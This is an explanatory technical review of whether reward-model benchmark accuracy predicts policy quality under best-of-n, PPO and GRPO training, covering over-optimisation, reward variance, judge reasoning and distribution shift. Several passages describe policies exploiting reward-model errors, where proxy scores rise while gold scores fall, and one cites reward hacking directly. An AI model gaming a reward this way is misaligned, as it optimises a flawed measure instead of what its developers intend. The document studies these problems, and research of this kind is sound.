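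Test prompts should also match the intended use. For best-of-n sampling on mathematics prompts, results had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reward models' accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with their accuracy on chat, code or safety. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another when they all train the same policy. The more test prompts they rewrote, the less well accuracy predicted the PPO results.

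Adding responses to each prompt helped a little. With five responses per prompt, which form ten pairs, the rank correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

This benefit is smaller once labelling effort is counted, because sorting five responses takes more comparisons than judging two. The team simulated labellers who sometimes make mistakes and fixed the number of comparisons they could make. More responses per prompt still helped with best-of-n, though the returns diminished quickly when few comparisons were allowed. They gave no significant advantage with PPO.

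Expected calibration error barely predicted results, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters.

### Accuracy and over-optimisation

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should reveal about over-optimisation if random error were the only problem. Under regressional Goodhart with bell curves, the share of a gain in proxy score that is real, d, is the variance of true reward divided by the total variance. The variances of true reward and noise also determine accuracy. If two random responses differ in true reward by x, the proxy ranks them wrongly when the difference in their noise exceeds x in the opposite direction. Averaging the chance of this over all values of x gives the error rate. The team solved the resulting integral numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

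d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

| Accuracy | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If a reward model has 70% accuracy, a three-point rise in its score would therefore correspond to a rise of about one point in true reward. Accuracy here means how often the model agrees with the true reward on randomly chosen responses, so a developer can't calculate this ratio from a benchmark with hand-picked pairs or noisy labels.

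Random error alone would never make gold scores fall. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, gold scores hardly fell as n increased when the gold reward model was trained on unaltered labels. With a gold model trained with 15% of its labels reversed, they fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although accuracy was similar in the two cases. Something other than random error must have caused this decline, and accuracy did not predict it. However, a gold model trained on some wrong labels is an odd stand-in for human preferences, so the contrast may be larger than it would be with real people.

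### Correct verdicts for poor reasons

Judges write out their reasons, so those can be checked too. Lai and colleagues began with Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge. The two judges had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. On pairs from RewardBench 2, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%.

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the judge in a separate run training Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response to a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

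The two judges differed in how often they reached the correct verdict for a poor reason. To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the known label or, for the HelpSteer3 dataset, on several people's written reviews. Gemini then checked whether the judge's reasoning identified the same decisive difference as the reference. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

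Lai and colleagues then compared seven judges: these two, Qwen3-8B, and four they had trained themselves. The first two columns of figures below give the correlations they reported between benchmark results and the average performance of the trained policies. The last two give the same correlations, recalculated from their published scores with RRM-32B left out.

| Benchmark | Correct verdict, all seven | Correct verdict and sound reason, all seven | Correct verdict, without RRM-32B | Correct verdict and sound reason, without RRM-32B |
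|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Checking the judges' reasons predicts the outcome better than ordinary accuracy does, with or without RRM-32B. But ordinary accuracy predicts so little largely because of that one judge, and on HelpSteer3 most of the difference between the two checks disappears without it. RRM-32B was also the only one of the seven judges from outside the policy's Qwen3 family, which could have contributed to the collapse.

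Two of the seven judges had also been trained to give reasons that match Gemini's explanations, so it is less surprising that they did well on a test of that match. Another judge, Qwen3-14B trained only on correct verdicts, is a counterexample. That training lowered its combined score for verdicts and reasons on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly better than the 59.1 for the policy trained with the original Qwen3-14B.

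Gemini both wrote the explanations and checked the judges against them, so the test could favour judges that reason like Gemini. The team compared Gemini's checks with human checks on 53 examples and found close agreement. That supports using Gemini as a checker, but the sample was small and came from only one judge. Developers can't use this test on scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

### Benchmarks for culture and personal preference

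A specialised benchmark can predict a policy's results better than a general one when the policy has a specialised job. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, and tested it by training Tulu 3 8B SFT on multilingual prompts with GRPO and 17 reward models. CARE accuracy accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (a correlation above 0.77), while accuracy on M-RewardBench, the multilingual version of RewardBench, accounted for less than 10%.

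In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage for individual preferences, but on much weaker evidence. In each of their 2,830 pairs, both responses are good but only one meets the particular user's needs. They used six scalar reward models to guide Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small policy, through best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger Qwen model then judged whether the resulting responses satisfied each user's rubric.

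| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The untrained policy scored 0.136. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two rival sets of personalised comparisons had lower correlations, at 0.09 for best-of-16 and at most 0.14 for PPO. But with six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so none of these correlations is high enough to show that a benchmark works.

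Most of the failure comes from one reward model, the smallest InternLM2, which had by far the lowest accuracy yet produced the second-best policy. Without it, the rank correlation for PPO would be 0.9. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy because they used many test questions, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models.

Best-of-16 sampling improved on the untrained policy with all six reward models, but PPO made the policy worse on average with two of them. Training with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which leads RewardBench 2, raised the score on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.361 but cut the score on questions about society from 0.138 to 0.022. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have made such failures more likely.

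### Why the results conflict

The table compares the experiments. Correlations are between benchmark accuracy and the results of optimisation, and those marked with an asterisk are rank correlations.

| Experiment | Reward models | Method | Who or what judged the results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human voters | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
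| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 9 good, matched | PPO | Nine standard tests | −0.26 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 17 | GRPO | Multilingual tasks | above 0.77 |
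| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language-model judge | 0.26* |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language-model judge | 0.37* |

Much of the conflict comes from which reward models the researchers chose. The same benchmark shows a high correlation when the models range from terrible to excellent and a low one when they are all good. Malik and colleagues' 113 models covered a wide range, while Lai and colleagues' seven fell within about four points of one another on HelpSteer3. A developer choosing among several respectable reward models is in a situation closer to Lai and colleagues'.

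The method of optimisation matters too. Best-of-n and DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, depend only on how a reward model scores responses from the starting policy, which is close to what a benchmark measures. PPO and GRPO keep producing new responses, which the reward model must also score correctly. This may also explain why lineage mattered in some experiments and not in others. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model is unrelated to Llama, yet using it with DPO produced one of the best Llama policies. Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models worked well in best-of-16 sampling and failed only under PPO. Ma and colleagues' results don't fully fit this explanation, because all six of their reward models came from outside the policy's family and two still worked well with PPO.

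Prediction also improves when the benchmark resembles the final evaluation. Chatbot Arena supplied the human votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, most of their training prompts, and the votes on the finished policies. Their result of 0.77 therefore shows that a reward model's accuracy on one group's preferences can predict that group's later choices, but it is weaker evidence about a product with different users.

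Of these teams, only Frick and colleagues had people vote on the trained policies, and they used DPO. The PPO experiments used gold reward models, standard tests or language-model judges instead, so they don't show how well a reward model's accuracy on human votes predicts which PPO-trained policy people will prefer.

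## Why equally accurate reward models can train policies differently

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 count the same as scores of 1 and −1. It also depends on the responses in the test set, which may be unlike anything the policy writes. Best-of-n sampling ignores gap size too, but PPO and GRPO use it, and they learn only from responses the policy has produced.

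Reward models that perform similarly in best-of-n sampling can behave differently in reinforcement learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes tests of several 3-billion-parameter reward models on a small Llama policy, using a larger gold reward model to measure the results. Three of the reward models did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but the policy quickly got worse during PPO with two of them.

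### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, propose a measure of what accuracy leaves out. For a given prompt, it is:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy. It is high when the reward model gives very different scores to responses that the policy is likely to write, so it depends on both the policy and the reward model. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so reward models need a common scale before their variances can be compared.

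Suppose a policy has three possible responses to the moon prompt, A, B and C. It produces A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. A is truly the best response and C the worst. Reward model 1 scores them 0.51, 0.50 and −1, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model 2 scores them 1, −1 and −0.5, so it wrongly ranks C above B.

The policy computes its probabilities from numbers called logits, one for each response in this example. Raising a response's logit makes it more probable. The gradient for each logit is:

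probability of the response × (its score − average score)

Under reward model 1, the average score is 0.49, so the gradient for A is 0.495 × 0.02, or about 0.01. Under reward model 2, the average is close to zero and the gradient for A is about 0.50.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.022 | 0.99 |
| Gradient for A | 0.010 | 0.498 |
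| Gradient for B | 0.005 | −0.493 |
| Gradient for C | −0.015 | −0.005 |

The more accurate reward model mostly discourages C, which the policy rarely writes, and raises A and B together. With reward model 2, the gap between A's and B's logits grows 200 times as fast. Reward model 2's mistake does little harm because B and C both score below average and both become less probable.

### Why low variance slows training

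The squared length of the gradient in this example is the sum of each squared probability times the squared distance of its score from the average. Squaring a probability never makes it larger, so this sum can't exceed the reward variance, which uses the unsquared probabilities. When the variance is close to zero, the gradient is too, and researchers call the objective flat because small changes to the policy hardly affect its average score.

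A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives, which govern how fast the gradient changes, are also small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound applies to both the reward model's own score and the true reward. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound can be very loose. In the example, the first gradient for A is 50 times weaker, but the 44-fold difference in variance makes the minimum time only 3.5 times longer. Because the bound is only a lower limit, high variance allows fast training but doesn't guarantee it.

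The proof covers any language model that uses softmax to turn logits into token probabilities. It assumes extremely small training steps and an exact gradient, averaged over all possible responses, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The formula's constant factor depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network.

Two further theorems require the stronger assumption that every response has its own adjustable logit, as in the example. Under this assumption, what the policy learns about one response doesn't carry over to similar responses, although it would in a real network.

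Under that assumption, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training improves it faster. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores, in the right order, to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good response and ranks almost everything else wrongly. Training the policy with the inaccurate model takes time at most proportional to one divided by the good response's starting probability, so it is fast only if the policy already writes that response reasonably often.

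The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first response but almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first, and hardly at all from the other. For a different policy the result can be reversed, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. This might help explain why Malik and colleagues' highest-scoring reward models improved a policy of a different lineage so little.

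None of this affects best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response available.

### Seven rewards for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on gold labels. The training pairs contained the policy's own responses for some prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for the rest. A sixth reward model kept the gold model's ranking but moved its scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale.

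| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, scores closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

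They then trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the gold score when measured on the policy's responses, and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback's.

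The perfectly accurate model with low variance improved the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. At first, training on a learned reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold scores themselves. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

The negative correlations were computed from only six reward models, and they arise partly because one of the six was designed to be perfectly accurate but have low variance. Among the five ordinary models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses correlate almost perfectly (above 0.99), so their results can't be used to tell which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance matters comes mainly from the two rewards with perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold score best, with a correlation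 of 0.94.

A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that raised the gold score the most differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most. The gold score didn't rise as much, because the high variance didn't make up for the reward model's poor accuracy.

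### When lower variance trains faster

The same research group has since found a case where the reward with lower starting variance works better. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policies that already write many mediocre responses and very few excellent ones.

Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 95% of the time and a bad one 4.9% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0.71, so the mediocre response is above average. The gradient for the mediocre response is 0.95 × 0.088, or about 0.08, compared with 0.0003 for the excellent one. Training therefore makes the mediocre response even more common and the excellent one rarer. Once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre response, the reward barely varies and training stalls.

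If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the excellent response is the only one above average, and it starts to gain probability immediately. The starting variance is 0.004 with this mistake and 0.15 without it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and responses that don't share features. If the mediocre response closely resembles the excellent one, rewarding it may be useful or even necessary.

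They saw a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen3 policy to satisfy two conditions in each response. Giving half the reward for each condition sometimes taught the policy only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. When the conditions were about equally easy at the start, the two schemes tended to work equally well.

Measuring reward variance once before training can't detect this kind of stall, so developers would also need to measure it during training.

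### GRPO's division by the group's spread

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between the two reward models in the earlier example. The rare response C is absent from 92% of groups of eight responses. If a group contains four copies of A and four of B, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.005 under reward model 1 and 1 under reward model 2. After the division, A's advantage is 1 and B's is −1 under both models.

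But when a group does contain C, for example four copies of A, three of B and one of C, reward model 1 gives them advantages of 0.39, 0.37 and −2.65, so the update again hardly separates A from B.

The division helps in the first case because the gap of 0.01 reflects a real difference in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose A and B are two kinds of response, and small changes in wording add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Real differences then account for only 1% of the variance in reward model 1's scores for A and B, compared with more than 99% for reward model 2. GRPO still enlarges reward model 1's scores about 20 times, so it gives both prompts similar weight even though one update is almost entirely noise.

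*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports the effect of removing the division for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a learned reward model. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its creative writing score on another test rose from 61.1 to 68.1, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with an exact check, where the reward had no noise.

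For pass-or-fail rewards, the division also changes which prompts affect training most. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The weight is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias.

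Another approach is to drop prompts with low reward variance. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted an agent's training prompts into six groups by this variance. The gradient from the task reward grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a term that keeps responses varied stayed the same. Those two terms therefore dominated the updates on low-variance prompts, and the agent drifted towards stock reasoning that did not depend on the prompt. Training only on the higher-variance prompts improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. The rewards came from the tasks, so it is uncertain whether filtering would help as much with a learned reward model, where some of the variance in scores may be error.

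Increasing the variance directly has the same difficulty. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but also increases the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, scaling did not change the pattern of results. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading out the scores in each GRPO group while keeping their average and order. This can widen gaps that come from errors as well as gaps that reflect real differences.

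### Small average errors and large losses

Equally accurate reward models can also differ on responses that the policy rarely writes at first but writes more often as training continues. This change in the policy's responses is called distribution shift.

Suppose a policy writes an ordinary response 99.99% of the time and a bad one 0.01% of the time, with true rewards of 0.6 and 0. The reward model scores the ordinary response correctly but gives the bad one a score of 1. Its average squared error on the policy's responses is only 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 pairs of those responses has an 82% chance of not including the bad one. But a policy that maximizes the reward model's score writes only the bad response, so its true reward is 0. Best-of-16 sampling from the original policy would select the bad response 0.16% of the time, and best-of-10,000 would select it 63% of the time.

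Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate the possible loss to how far a policy has moved. For each response, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, then average this ratio over the new policy's responses. The result, called the coverage coefficient C, is 1 if nothing has changed and 10,000 for the policy that writes only the bad response. A standard inequality then gives:

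average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × average squared error under the starting policy)

In the example, the right-hand side is √(10,000 × 0.0001), or 1, which is exactly the reward model's error on the bad response.

They also prove that no method can always avoid such losses. Fix a prompt, a starting policy and an average squared error, and let the method sample responses and see their scores and probabilities but not their true rewards. For any C from 16 up to the largest value the starting policy allows, there is a true reward and a reward model with that average error for which the method falls short of some policy, with a coverage coefficient of at most C, by at least:

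¼ × √(C × average squared error)

With an average squared error of 0.0001 and a C of 10,000, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25. A small average error on the starting policy's responses therefore can't guarantee a small shortfall later, though a typical reward model may cause a smaller one than this worst case.

Huang and colleagues show that even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss from best-of-n sampling shrinks only as the two-thirds power of the reward model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error). Cutting that error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore cut the loss by a factor of about 100. They also present a more cautious selection method whose loss shrinks in direct proportion to the error.

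Rare errors may do no harm if training is short. In the last example, the gradient for the bad response starts at only 0.00004. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a faulty reward stays close to one trained on the true reward for a limited time, provided the misjudged responses are rare enough at the start. The guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. If the errors have size 1 and the two policies may differ by at most one percentage point, the starting probability of the misjudged responses must be below about one in a million for the guarantee to cover one unit of training time, and below about four in 100 billion for it to cover two. These time units are theoretical and don't translate directly into training steps.

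### The dispute over on-policy test responses

If a reward model's errors matter most on responses that the policy writes, it should presumably be tested on those responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate of the five ordinary models on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. They found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

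This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from using on-policy test responses. The table shows the rank correlation between accuracy and the results of optimisation for each of the five sources of responses they tried.

| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the starting policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
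| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench (many models) | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. For PPO, the correlation was 0.04 higher than with RewardBench's responses, which is within the reported margin of about 0.05.

Both findings could be right, because the reward models varied in different ways in the two studies. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in their share of wrong training labels. Wrong labels probably reduce accuracy on every model's responses, so any reasonable set of responses would show the drop. Razin and colleagues' reward models had learned from different responses, so one could be accurate on one set of responses and inaccurate on another. A developer choosing among public reward models is closer to the second situation, since those models learned from different data.

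Another possible reason why Wen and colleagues saw so little benefit is that the starting policy's responses gradually stop being on-policy during PPO.

More recent evidence supports matching the prompts. Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models each, and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the policies' training set. The two sets of examples differed in both prompts and responses, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute.

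### Checks on the policy's own responses

Reward variance is easy to measure because it needs no labels. A developer can have the policy write eight responses to each of a few hundred training prompts, score them all and count the prompts whose responses get nearly the same score. To find out how much of the spread in scores is noise, the developer can have a judge score the same response several times, or have a scalar reward model score several paraphrases of it. People can then compare pairs of the policy's responses to measure the reward model's on-policy accuracy. Repeating these checks during training would show whether the variance has collapsed or the reward model has become less accurate.

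Shang and colleagues tested a version of accuracy that takes the policy into account. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because training will generally make those responses less probable. For example, if the policy's average score is 0, scoring the preferred response −1.2 and the rejected one −0.8 isn't counted as a mistake. This measure usually predicted the rise in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations stayed below 0.4, and some versions of accuracy had negative correlations. Giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

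*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but the verdict-only judges generally trained better policies, as rated by a learned gold judge. Distribution shift could explain this, but the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge's preferences may have shifted on the new responses.

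*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a more direct check during training, which compared the rewards from a new judge and a standard judge with an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small Qwen3 policy wrote in each run. Both judges were calibrated only on responses from four other models. The new judge's probabilities tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as the standard judge's, and its average reward never rose above that accuracy. But the better reward only partly led to a better policy, because in some groups of responses neither judge gave the policy much to learn from.
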